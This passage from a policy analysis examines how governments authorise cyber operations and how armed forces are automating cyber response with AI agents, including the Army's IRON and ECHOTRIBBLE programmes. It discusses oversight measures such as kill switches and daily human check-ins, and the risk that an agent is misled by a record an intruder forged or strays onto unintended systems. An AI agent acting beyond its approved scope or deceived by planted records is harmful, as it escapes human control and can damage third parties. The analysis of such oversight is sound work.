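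Under Section 1642, the National Command Authority (usually the president and the defence secretary) may authorise Cyber Command to respond to cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. It must first find that the country is running an active, systematic and ongoing campaign of cyberattacks against the United States. The response must be "appropriate and proportional" and may aim to disrupt, defeat or deter the attacks. Because the finding covers a whole campaign, it can support many operations. It would be hard to argue that any of the four states has not been running such a campaign at most times since 2018, so the condition probably does little to limit operations.

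Another provision of federal law does require the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. But an exchange that takes minutes could be over before the committees are notified, and they could then only investigate.

### The case for speed and the case for review

The Biden administration opened a review of NSPM-13, and a dispute over it became public in 2022. The National Security Council reportedly objected that the military needs White House approval to use any other weapon system outside combat. The State Department and others complained that the military could act without considering diplomacy or the norms that the United States was urging other countries to follow.

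The memorandum's defenders included Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Senator Angus King, an independent, who had co-chaired a congressional commission on cyber strategy. In a letter to Biden quoted by SC Media, they warned that weakening the memorandum would suggest to adversaries that the United States was unwilling to use its cyber capabilities. Gallagher separately objected to bringing in other agencies "in the midst of the execution phase".

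Gallagher's complaint about timing is the stronger of the two. If operators have spent four months getting into a server and the adversary may abandon it tomorrow, a committee meeting next week is too late. But the agency can consult diplomats during those four months, while the operators are still working. Delegation does seem to save important time in operations nobody could have planned for, such as those that exploit a sudden opportunity or respond to an attack already under way. The point about deterrence is harder to assess, because an adversary who has not read NSPM-13 may not notice which official signs the order.

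Reviewers also know things that operators don't. A colonel can estimate what his tool will do to a server in Frankfurt, but the State Department is more likely to know how the German government will feel about it. The compromise reported in PubKGroup's *Defense Would Keep State in the Loop Under New "Notifications" Agreement* would give the State Department more say over whether and when to tell a third country that American operators were about to enter its networks. As described, it would adjust the delegation but leave it in place. Biden had reportedly not yet approved it.

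Experience since 2018 mildly favours those who wanted faster authorisation. General Nakasone told Congress in 2021 that Cyber Command had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election, and none is known to have set off an exchange of attacks. If delegation alone made escalation likely, there would probably be some public sign of it by now. But people chose and ran these operations, mostly outside any acute crisis, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if an automated system had the same authority.

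### The 2026 memorandum on AI

In June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which replaces a Biden memorandum on AI in national security. It mostly concerns buying AI quickly from several suppliers, but some of its definitions bear on delegation to machines.

Trump ordered the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control. On that definition, software cannot be part of the chain, so an AI system could not hold the secretary's delegated power as a general can.

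That leaves open how much a general with that power may delegate to software. The memorandum requires "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This describes a human on the loop. The definition sets no time limit, so a person who reads the log the next morning and fixes what went wrong might satisfy it. Commanders remain accountable for protecting constitutional rights and privacy, but nothing in the public text requires them to approve individual actions.

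A clause about suppliers requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The purpose, which is reasonable, is to stop a supplier from switching off a weapon in wartime. But if a military cyber agent went wrong, its developer, who might understand the fault best, should not under the clause be able to stop it unilaterally, so the government would need a way to shut the agent down itself.

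### Directive 3000.09 and its missing update

NSPM-11 also gave the secretary of war, as the administration calls the defence secretary, 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as central to an argument in Washington about using AI to drop bombs. No public version of the update seems to have appeared by early October.

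The update would matter here because it could end the 2023 version's exclusion of cyberspace capabilities, reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The exclusion has some logic, because a rule designed around missiles and drones could cover even spam filters on military bases if it applied to cyber without changes. The original also dates from 2012, when few people were thinking about AI agents that could hack. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that produced it, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the 2023 version was the first major update since then.

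Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber operations, but some of its rules would be useful for those conducted abroad. Designers must build autonomous weapons to finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If a weapon can't do that, it has to stop or ask its operator before continuing. Under such a rule, a cyber agent ordered to disable one server by midnight would have to halt or ask its operator if the job spread to other servers or ran past midnight. The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Pentagon could write these protections into its cyber policy, and may already have done so in secret.

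The June 2026 order does not require the secretary to end the exclusion. He could comply with the order by revising only the rules on drones.

Pentagon and Senate plans for autonomous warfare deal with who buys and operates robots, and do not change who approves cyber operations. On 30 September Secretary Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is meant to produce a plan for a new autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would create a similar command with its own budget and career fields. The Pentagon is also expected to publish a new cyber strategy. Its earlier strategies set priorities, such as confronting adversaries before they reach American networks, and left approval powers to other documents.

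### Private companies and written approval

The strictest approval rule in the recent American documents is in the one that sounds most aggressive, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). In that document, issued in August, Trump ordered a programme to use private companies in cyber operations against foreign criminal gangs. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, put Americans' reported losses to cybercrime at more than $20.8 billion in 2025.

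The companies can propose operations but don't get a licence to hack back. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, consult each other on each proposal. They must review "every cyber operations package" and give written approval before anyone acts. A company has to pass vetting, and the departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. If a company discovers that it has exceeded its approval, for example by hitting a computer in the United States by mistake, it must stop and report.

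The public text has no emergency exception. A company that sees an attack coming against a power station must immediately notify the programme's coordination centre, but it gets no extra power to act. It may still take ordinary defensive measures.

The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. This limit is much looser than Obama's definition of significant consequences. The directors could approve an operation that would enrage a foreign government and bring retaliation against American banks, as long as it was unlikely to seriously hurt anyone or amount to a use of force. They have to coordinate with the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, any of which might object, but the public text does not require them to refer such a case to the president.

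The risk is greatest where criminals and governments overlap. The programme may not target a group that is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. A gang that mostly commits fraud but occasionally does favours for Russian intelligence would therefore be a permitted target. Officials must also assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Russian officials might see an operation against such a gang as an attack on their contractors, even if American officials saw it as action against criminals.

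It is unclear whether company or government staff will carry out the operations. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that one clause refers to operations "by personnel of their respective departments", so companies might only build tools and suggest targets. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says the memorandum lacks key details. The directors have until 11 October 2026 to settle the operating procedures, and much of what they decide may stay secret.

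### Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands

Japan has tried to write both the check and the exception into a public statute. In May 2025 its parliament passed a law on active cyber defence, a considerable change for a country whose constitution renounces war. In Japan, the term includes monitoring some communications data for signs of attack and entering a hostile server to neutralise it, even if the server is abroad and no armed attack has taken place.

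In Japan, specially designated police officers may neutralise a server when leaving it alone would risk serious harm to life or property. The prime minister can order the military, known as the Self-Defence Forces, to join in against unusually sophisticated foreign attacks. The police and the military each need approval before acting from an independent commission, whose members can be appointed only with the consent of both houses of parliament. If the server is abroad, they must also consult the foreign minister.

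When there is no time to get the commission's approval, the officers may act first and notify it afterwards. This exception is broader than Obama's emergency provision because officials well below cabinet level can decide that there is no time, but narrower because its purpose is to stop a dangerous attack and the law gives no general power to retaliate. Cyberattacks often look urgent, so the exception could become the normal procedure. The government plans to have the whole system working by 2027, so there is little experience yet to judge it by.

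Under Article 37 of Switzerland's Intelligence Service Act, in force since 2017, the intelligence service may enter and disrupt foreign computers that are being used to attack Swiss critical infrastructure. The Federal Council, the seven ministers who jointly head the government, must decide on each such measure. Spying on a foreign computer needs only the approval of the defence minister, after consulting two other ministers. Swiss law therefore treats disruption as more serious than espionage, as states usually have in their reactions to the two. The Federal Council will not be able to decide within thirty seconds of an attack, a delay the Swiss parliament presumably accepted.

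The Netherlands started with strict prior approval and then loosened it. Under a 2017 law, Dutch intelligence services needed a minister's permission to hack a target, and an independent board had to find the permission lawful before they began, except in urgent cases. The services complained that they could not get approval as fast as state hackers moved between servers. For operations against countries with offensive cyber programmes, a temporary act that came into force in 2024 lets the services follow a hostile group to new servers without going back to the board for each one. In exchange, a second oversight body can examine operations in progress and order the services to stop.

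The Dutch rules mostly concern espionage and are still written for hacking done by people. But the arrangement would be easier to adapt to automated systems than the Swiss or Japanese ones, because a target group is approved in advance, the details can change, and an outsider can interrupt the operation. The adapted arrangement would work only if the outsider could act quickly enough.

### Approval by people, action by software

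No public part of these documents gives software the power to authorise an operation. The approvers are presidents, ministers, department heads, commissions and two programme directors. NSPM-11 comes closest to giving a reason, since it refers to a chain of command made up of individuals.

An approval can still cover many actions that no person decides individually. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, spread between computers by itself and attacked when it recognised the right equipment. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It attacked each centrifuge without separate approval, though someone presumably approved the operation. PPD-20, issued two years later, did not prohibit this. An agency could have obtained the president's approval for an operation and let software carry it out, so long as the expected effects matched what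 he had approved.

An AI agent would take the same arrangement further. Stuxnet's makers specified what it should look for, but an agent that chose its own route through a network could reach systems its operators had never heard of. The official judging the likely consequences would know the agent's goal but not the steps it would take.

The August 2026 memorandum is the hardest of the American documents to reconcile with an automatic counterstrike, because it requires written approval before each operation. How much the two approving directors decide depends on what a "package" covers. If it covers disabling one named server on a given day, they decide on the specific operation. If it covers using an AI agent to disrupt a gang's computers for the next six months, they approve a mission and software picks the targets. The memorandum also directs the coordination centre to use automation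 "to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate". Companies could use AI to fill in the standard templates, and the centre could use it to sort them. If the directors received three hundred packages a week, they would probably sign most of them, and their written approval would become a formality.

Authority is rarely an issue when defenders respond inside their own networks. Both the American and foreign rules focus on access to other people's systems and leave blocking and isolation to the network's owner.

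### What the classified parts could contain

PPD-20 gives some idea of what secrecy hides from the public, because its drafters marked the classification of almost every paragraph. The definitions of network defence and significant consequences were unclassified, but the rule that the president had to approve any operation likely to have significant consequences was secret. So were the emergency power and the request for proposals on levels of delegation.

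NSPM-11 and the August memorandum each have a classified annex, although the one for NSPM-11 was not due until 90 days after the president signed. An annex might contain only routine details such as code names, contact lists and the titles of offices. It could also contain the terms that matter most for automation: whether an operator may let an agent choose its targets, how long an approval lasts, and what the agent must do if it loses contact with its operator. The published text does not rule out an annex making exceptions to it. The August memorandum's annex shapes both the workflow and how officials decide whether a group is criminal or an arm of a foreign state.

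A foreign government has the same problem as the citizen, with more at stake. Russian planners can read that two American officials must give written approval for each operation against a criminal gang. But they can't read NSPM-13, so they don't know what the defence secretary may order by himself or whether he has delegated any of that authority to software. If their servers went down within seconds of an intrusion, they would have to guess whether an American official had ordered the shutdown. If they guessed wrong, they might respond to a malfunction as if it were deliberate.

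## Where network defence becomes action against foreign systems

A defender who finds an intruder can respond in ways that range from discarding a few packets of data to destroying a computer on another continent, and people call most of these responses "defence". The risk of escalation depends largely on where a response takes effect and whether it is reversible.

| Response | Where it takes effect | Can anyone undo it? | What the other state would notice |
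|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address or isolate a machine | The defender's network | Usually, within minutes | A dead connection |
| Feed the intruder decoys | The defender's network | Yes | Nothing, until someone spots a fake |
| Ask a provider to cut traffic | The provider's network | Yes | A rented server that goes quiet |
| Redirect the attacker's domain | A domain registry | Yes, within hours or days | Malware that stops reporting |
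| Remove malware from victims' machines | Those machines, sometimes in many countries | Rarely | Lost access, perhaps a press release |
| Disable a foreign server | Another country | Depends on the method | Damage from an uncertain source |
| Retaliate against an unrelated target | Another country | Depends on the method | An attack |

### From a blocked address to a foreign server

Blocking is the simplest response. A firewall discards packets from a listed address, or software on a laptop disconnects the laptop from everything except the security team's console, so that a technician can reconnect it later. The side effects fall on the defender's own staff and customers. Blocking one address may affect more people than expected, because a mobile network can put thousands of subscribers behind a single public address.

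A careful defender can also use deception without acting against foreign systems. A decoy server holds plausible but worthless files, some of which contact the defender when a thief opens them and reveal the thief's network address. Planting a file that deletes data on the thief's computer would be action against a foreign system, even though the thief copied the file there.

When hostile traffic comes from a rented server, the defender can ask the hosting company to switch it off. In a flooding attack, the defender may also need their own internet provider to filter the traffic before it arrives, because junk data that reaches the firewall has already filled the connection. The crudest remedy is blackholing, in which the provider discards everything addressed to the victim, including messages from genuine customers. This protects the provider's other clients but cuts the victim off from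 the internet, as the attacker intended.

Malware often finds its controller by looking up a domain name. If a court or registry gives investigators control of that name, the infected machines connect to the investigators' servers instead, a technique called sinkholing. The machines stay infected but no longer receive the attacker's orders. In 2014 a federal court in Nevada let Microsoft take over domains belonging to No-IP, a service that many criminals used. No-IP said that millions of innocent users lost service. Microsoft returned the domains within days, so the action was reversible, but returning them did not undo the disruption to customers.

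Disabling a foreign server usually means breaking into it. Operators exploit a flaw, then stop the hostile program, change the passwords or wipe the disk. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and the international law of sovereignty and intervention* (Schmitt, 2020) classes an operation against a system that had no part in the attack as offensive, even when the motive was defensive.

In PPD-20, the White House told agencies to use the least intrusive methods feasible and generally to reserve defensive operations abroad for threats that network defence or law enforcement could not stop in time. A committee could still recommend such an operation because it was faster or more efficient than the alternatives.

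### Removing malware from other people's machines

Police operations against malware provide the best public record of governments changing software on machines they don't own. These operations take weeks or years, even though the commands take effect in moments.

Criminals used the Emotet malware to break into companies and sell the access to other gangs. German investigators began working on it in 2018, and police in several countries took over its servers in January 2021. German federal police wrote a replacement file, and Dutch police put it on Emotet's servers, where infected computers downloaded it as a routine update. The file cut the gang off at once but didn't uninstall Emotet until 25 April, which gave network owners three months to look for anything else the gang had left.

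The US Justice Department estimated that Emotet had infected about 1.6 million computers worldwide. Investigators relied on the criminal procedure of their own countries, and no single court had authority over all the machines that received the file police had substituted for the malware. The Justice Department specified that foreign officers, not FBI agents, had made the substitution.

PlugX, an espionage tool, raised the problem of jurisdiction more directly. The Justice Department attributed one version to Mustang Panda, a group it said the Chinese government had paid. In September 2023 the French company Sekoia bought, for $7, an abandoned internet address from which infected machines still requested instructions, and found tens of thousands of them connecting each day. Sekoia could have sent every one of these machines PlugX's built-in command to delete itself, but it offered to let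 each government decide for its own territory.

French authorities began removing the malware in July 2024. A federal court in Pennsylvania issued the first of nine American warrants that August. The last expired on 3 January 2025, about sixteen months after Sekoia acquired the address. By then the FBI had cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks.

An emergency can shorten this. Microsoft disclosed attacks on its Exchange mail servers on 2 March 2021, and by mid-April, about six weeks later, a court in Houston had let the FBI delete the intruders' back doors from hundreds of servers. The owners of these machines bear the risk that a removal goes wrong, and some learn of the removal only afterwards. The FBI tested the PlugX command before using it. The makers of Welchia, a worm that spread in 2003 partly to remove another worm, took less care, and their worm clogged the networks it entered.

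A government that loses access this way may object, and its hackers may retaliate. In 2024, the FBI disrupted a network of infected devices run by Flax Typhoon, a group based in China. The hackers responded with a flood of traffic and chose to stop only when they learned that they were attacking the FBI, according to Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026).

### MonsterMind

In an interview that Wired published in August 2014, Edward Snowden told the journalist James Bamford that the NSA was working on software called MonsterMind. He said it would scan traffic for patterns that indicated known or suspected foreign attacks and fire back without warrants or human involvement. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* gives his example of how this could go wrong, in which someone in China makes an attack look Russian and the United States retaliates against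 a Russian hospital.

The only evidence for MonsterMind is Snowden's account in a single interview. No document describing it seems to have become public, and the NSA declined to comment on the specifics. Snowden said that it was "in the works", so it may never have operated. He had unusual access to secret files, and many of his other disclosures rested on genuine documents, so the claim deserves some weight. But as a contractor, he could have mistaken a proposal for a settled plan.

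It is also unclear what "fire back" meant. The software could have sent forged messages that close a connection, which would do almost no damage, or wiped the machine at the other end. The account of MonsterMind is therefore good evidence that someone with inside knowledge thought automatic counter-attack was under consideration in 2014, but it does little to show that any state has built it.

### When a response breaches sovereignty

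Governments disagree about whether a small disruption of a foreign computer is unlawful. In 2018 the British attorney general said that there was no specific rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace. France considers any effect that another state produces on French territory by digital means a breach of sovereignty. Schmitt thinks that the rule exists and that physical damage clearly breaks it. A permanent loss of function probably does too, but there is no consensus about lesser effects.

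Suspending a server for an hour might be lawful in the British government's view but unlawful in the French government's. Software that acted abroad would have to apply the threshold of whichever country the server was in, and most governments have not published theirs.

A harmless act can also be a breach if only the local government may do it, and law enforcement is the standard example. By Schmitt's reasoning, police who delete malware from a computer in another state without its consent violate that state's sovereignty, even if the computer runs better afterwards. Most lawyers think that spying on the same computer is not in itself unlawful. It is odd that deleting malware is treated more strictly than spying, but the rule supports Sekoia's decision to let each government choose.

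The rule against breaching another state's sovereignty doesn't depend on intent. Edward Snowden claimed that the NSA tried to hack a major Syrian router in 2012 and disabled it by mistake, temporarily crippling the country's internet access. If that happened, a technical error turned an act of espionage into a probable violation. An AI agent exploring an unfamiliar network could make the same kind of mistake.

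### Whether software could take a lawful countermeasure

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking international law or repair the harm. The conditions for countermeasures come from articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Many governments accept them as customary law, although Brazil questioned the status of some of the articles in 2021, according to a collection of national positions kept by NATO's cyber defence centre, CCDCOE.

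In 2017 a group of experts invited by the centre applied these rules to cyber operations in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, which is influential but not binding. The experts recognised that worms and software agents can operate by themselves but did not examine the legal consequences, as the centre's later volume, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021), points out. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* tests software against each condition and concludes that current systems could not reliably meet them without people.

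A countermeasure is lawful only in response to an unlawful act by a state. Software can trace an address or match malware to an earlier case, but it cannot easily establish that a government directed the attacker, because the proof may be an informant's report or a payment. Most of the Tallinn Manual experts thought that even an honest and reasonable mistake would not excuse a misdirected countermeasure, though a minority disagreed. Schmitt sides with the majority, because otherwise the victim would suffer for someone else's mistake. On that view, a strike on a Russian hospital, the example Snowden gave, would be unlawful however carefully engineers had written the code.

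A state may use a countermeasure to secure compliance or reparation but not to punish, and must end it once the other state complies. Software can detect when a flood of traffic has stopped, but it would have much more trouble determining whether a spy has left a network or merely gone quiet.

Before taking countermeasures, an injured state must normally call on the other state to stop, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. An absolute duty to do this would rule out instant responses, but the articles on state responsibility make an exception for urgent countermeasures. The United States, France and the Netherlands reject a duty of notice when it would let the target prepare, and Britain objects that notice could reveal sensitive capabilities. Stroppa reads the urgent exception more narrowly, arguing that a state may skip the announcement but must still demand that the attack stop,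 although some scholars doubt that this demand is compulsory. Software could send the demand a second before acting, but a foreign ministry could not answer in that time.

Under the rule of proportionality, the response must be commensurate with the injury, taking account of how serious the violation was and what rights were at stake. Software can count the machines lost and the hours of disruption, but comparing a day without hospital records to a day without tax collection requires a judgement about what matters. The comparison must also include harm that spreads to connected systems.

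Reversibility is the easiest condition to build in, because designers could limit a system to actions such as suspending a process and forbid it to wipe disks. But a target's real server may behave differently from the one in the laboratory, and a suspended process may have been doing something important.

Officials could meet several legal conditions before the software acts. For example, a government might attribute a long hacking campaign to a neighbour's army, demand that it stop, offer talks, and warn that it will suspend for an hour any server in that country used for another attack. The software would then have to decide only whether a new attack belongs to the same campaign. This seems to be the best legal argument for automatic action abroad, though Stroppa would probably object that urgent measures require a decision in each case.

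It also has two weaknesses. Anyone who copied the campaign's tools could forge the signals that trigger the response. Capable attackers also often work through servers in third countries, whose governments have done nothing unlawful. If the response permanently disabled a machine there, calling it a countermeasure against the neighbour would not excuse the harm to the third country.

### Necessity and self-defence

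The plea of necessity covers some of these cases. A state may break an obligation to a country that did nothing wrong if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest against grave and imminent peril. It need not know who the attacker is, but it must not seriously impair the other country's essential interests or have contributed to the situation.

The plea of necessity suits software better in one respect, because it does not require attribution. But a program would have to recognise a grave peril to the nation, and Schmitt points out that even an attack on a nuclear facility might not gravely affect an essential interest. France treats each use of the plea as a political decision. A state must also prefer a lawful alternative if one would work, and disconnecting its own system is lawful, so it could rarely plead necessity for an automated response until it had tried disconnecting.

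Self-defence requires an armed attack. To count as one, a cyber operation would have to cause at least something like significant injury or physical damage. Stroppa notes that no state or international organisation had publicly described a cyber operation as reaching that level. A program that relied on self-defence would be applying a threshold that governments have not settled.

Schmitt is less troubled by autonomy than Stroppa is, and concludes that it mostly creates uncertainty about facts and leaves the rules unchanged. The two views are compatible. Software doesn't have to understand the law for a state to use it lawfully, but the state is responsible for whatever the software does.

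### Automating only what can be undone at home

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that defenders who wait for human review can lose a contest fought at machine speed, and that a reviewer who approves actions he cannot check adds delay but no safety. It still calls for rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from uncontained ones. A strict version of those rules would let software act alone only when the action is reversible and stays on the defender's own network.

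Stroppa reaches a similar but looser position on legal grounds. She thinks software could cautiously carry out retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as refusing traffic from another state. One of her examples is a program that responds to an attack by gaining access to the attacker's network and leaving that access unused until officials decide what to do. That may be lawful in peacetime, but it would leave one more intrusion for nervous defenders to find in a crisis. The own-network rule would prohibit such access, which makes it the better rule for avoiding escalation.

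The strict rule weakens defence only slightly, because blocking and isolation would stay automatic. The Cipher Brief's cyber example is automatic patching, which the rule would allow on systems where a faulty patch could be removed. Defenders would mainly lose the ability to shut down a foreign machine during a flood of malicious traffic, and they can replace some of that by agreeing in advance with their internet providers which traffic to filter.

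An attack on a water company might come through a university server in a neutral country. Under the rule, software would block the connection, shut off remote access to the valves and alert the university, but leave the server alone. If the attacker moved to another server, the software would block that too. If the blocking failed and the university didn't answer, officials could consider a plea of necessity. They would have to judge whether stopping the attack was worth the damage to the university, a judgement the software would probably make badly. But a fast attack might do its damage while they were deciding.

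An infected hospital machine is a harder case because it may be well inside the defender's network. A technician can reconnect an isolated computer in seconds, but if it was showing a surgeon a scan, reconnecting it doesn't undo the harm. So the rule has to cover a command's consequences as well as the command itself. The hospital would need to list in advance which machines software may isolate completely, which it may cut off only from the internet, and which it may not touch until a clinician agrees, and the list would have to be kept up to date. If attackers were using an infected machine in a foreign hospital as a relay, the defender should treat it like the university's server.

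"One's own network" also needs a definition, because a ministry may rent servers in another country and its forces may use an ally's network. PPD-20's definition of network defence depends on the owner's consent, which works better than geography. Under that definition, a ministry could isolate its rented server abroad if its contract allowed it, but it couldn't act on the machine next to it without its owner's consent.

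The scale of a block also matters. Blocking one foreign address is routine, but if a state blocked every address in a rival country during a military crisis, the rival's generals might think that war was about to start. This could happen even though the larger block is just as reversible, takes place entirely at home, and would be lawful in the view of the Tallinn Manual experts, who accepted that a state may refuse another state's traffic. Software should therefore need a person's approval to block more than a set amount of foreign traffic, and its blocks should expire unless someone renews them.

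## What armed forces and companies have automated so far

Armed forces use some of the same software that companies use to lock accounts and isolate laptops, and the US Army is paying for more ambitious products. No government admits to running software that disrupts foreign computers without human approval, but the Army has picked a company to build something close to it.

### Playbooks and agents

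Much automated response follows a playbook, a script of conditions and actions written in advance. A typical one might cut off any server that starts sending data to an address on a threat list, unless the server is on a second list of machines that must stay connected. The same conditions always trigger the same actions, so an auditor can read the script beforehand and know what it will do.

An AI agent gets a goal and a set of tools instead of a fixed playbook. A language model reads the alert, chooses something to look up, reads the result, and repeats this until it acts or closes the case. Suppose a payroll server sends a large file to an unfamiliar address at 2 a.m. A playbook would isolate the server, and staff would not be paid on Friday. An agent might search the help-desk records, find that the company is moving its payroll to a new supplier that night, and leave the server alone.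 But an intruder with access to the help desk could write the same record, and the agent might accept it as true. An agent might also reach a different conclusion if it saw the same alert again, so passing a test is weaker evidence of future behavior for an agent than for a script.

Many commercial products combine a trained model, which estimates how likely an attack is, with fixed rules that set the response. When Microsoft's Defender rates an attack as likely enough, it can disable a user's account without approval, or make other protected machines block communication with an infected one. Customers choose how much to delegate when Defender finds suspicious files. One setting lets it remove them from any folder without asking, and another requires approval for files in core system folders. Darktrace, a British company, sells software that learns how each device normally behaves and blocks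 unusual connections, either immediately or after a person confirms, depending on the customer's settings.

American federal agencies are buying systems intended to do more. In February 2026 Wraithwatch, an AI security company, announced a $30 million contract for a platform that is meant to model agencies' networks continuously and deploy defences "at machine speed" (Daigle, 2026, *Cyberdefense company to leverage AI tools for U.S. federal agencies*). This description comes from the company, which had not yet delivered the platform.

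### The US Army's agents at home

The Army's existing tools mostly find intruders and leave the response to soldiers. NimbusAI searches the Army's main store of security data and flags likely threats. An officer who works on it said in an article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, that soldiers could now concentrate on how to intercept threats instead of searching for them. Panoptic Junction, a monitoring system begun under President Biden, does a similar job. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, says it detects malicious activity about 90 per cent of the time, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. That figure does not show how often the system flags harmless activity, which matters a great deal once software acts on the flags. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports that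 Pugh wants software to respond to threats itself.

In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people, to build agents that do specific soldiers' jobs, such as data engineering and analysis. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* reports that by August the command had 17 teams using agents to search the Defense Department's network every day. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said at the time that "we have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf."

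Eubank was equally firm in October, when he told an Army conference that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop," Ceder reported for Military Times. A governance board in the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Agents practise in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before they work on the Army's network. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) quotes Eubank as saying that none had "strayed" so far, a claim outsiders can't check. He expects to loosen the limits as the agents improve, and described the problem as "how do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?"

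Eubank seems to use "in the loop" to mean something looser than approving each action. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, he said that every machine team "checks in with the human team daily". The gap between check-ins hardly matters if an agent only searches, but if it also locks accounts, people are reviewing its actions after the event. Eubank also said that an agent had finished in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. People can't properly check six months of work in a morning, so a daily review will catch less as the agents get faster.

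Project Griffin is the Army's main attempt to let software respond as well as search. It grew out of a series of exercises with industry. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) describes the one held at the Pentagon in April, where companies including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft worked through a hypothetical crisis in the Indo-Pacific. In the scenario, an adversary's AI attacked Army networks faster than human defenders could respond, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. The designers assumed the problem that Griffin is supposed to solve, so the exercise is not evidence of how common such attacks are.

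The Army took bids for about a week in August and received 108. In October it chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology contractor, for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. The sum is small by Pentagon standards and pays only for a trial.

The companies are to build a program called IRON, which would sit between the Army's sensors and its security tools. When activity crosses a set threshold, IRON would examine the context and order the tools to act, for instance by isolating a machine or blocking traffic, according to Intelligence Community News' summary, *Army seeks Project Griffin*. For now, the orders fall under seven functions, including temporary firewall blocks and patching, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*.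 As described, IRON would choose from a list of actions and act only on the Army's part of the network.

The Army also wants administrators to be able to adjust the confidence threshold for each level of IRON's response. It asked for an undo function, presumably to reverse blocks that have already happened, and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher levels within seconds.

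These requirements are sensible, and they assume that IRON will sometimes act before a human has checked. Pugh said the aim was to respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". Eubank sounded less certain about the timing. According to The Vanguard USA, he said the open question was "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?"

### ECHOTRIBBLE

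The Army wants the agents in its ECHOTRIBBLE programme to navigate an adversary's networks by themselves, identify a target and "neutralize" it, which could mean disabling it temporarily or for good. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept on 19 October, describes the programme using documents that Army Cyber Command had circulated to possible contractors. The Army told bidders that the programme was "primarily focused" on offensive missions.

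Much of this was already public. The Army posted a notice on 16 July asking companies for proposals, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a Georgia non-profit that runs the programme with the Army, published slides about it on its website. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, reports that companies sent in 65 papers, five companies presented in October, and the assessors picked one on 8 October without naming it publicly. According to the slides, a prototype is planned for about 23 November, six months after the start of work. That date looks optimistic, with the contract still to come in October.

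The tool the Army wants "must operate with minimal human oversight" and should report back as little as possible. Operators can set triggers beforehand that define what to attack and where. A person would therefore choose the mission and its limits but have little role in what followed. Sparse reporting helps a weapon stay hidden, but it also gives the operator less chance to notice a mistake. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about preventing unintended damage.

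The experts whom Biddle consulted worried about how the agents would reach their targets and whether they would use good judgement. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security firm, asked whether an agent might, on the way to its target, take down an American water utility that the adversary was using as a base. William Marcellino of RAND said that even a 19-year-old Marine with a rifle knows enough about the world to see when he probably shouldn't do something, and that current public AI lacks this knowledge. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* reports both comments.

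Novotny, Cyber Command's first AI officer, is less worried. He said in April that existing military rules already govern the risk to civilians, and that anyone training a model to hack a whole country would know beforehand about its hospitals and schools (Axios, *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026). That is a reasonable answer to the fear that an agent will be sent against a hospital. It applies less well to Anderson's water utility, because nobody would have known that the adversary was there.

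ECHOTRIBBLE is good evidence of what the Army wants, but no working tool is publicly known, so it reveals little about what the Army can do. It is also unlikely to be the most advanced American project of its kind, because the programme held an open event for vendors and left its slides online, and the military would probably be more secretive about its most advanced work.

### Other armed forces

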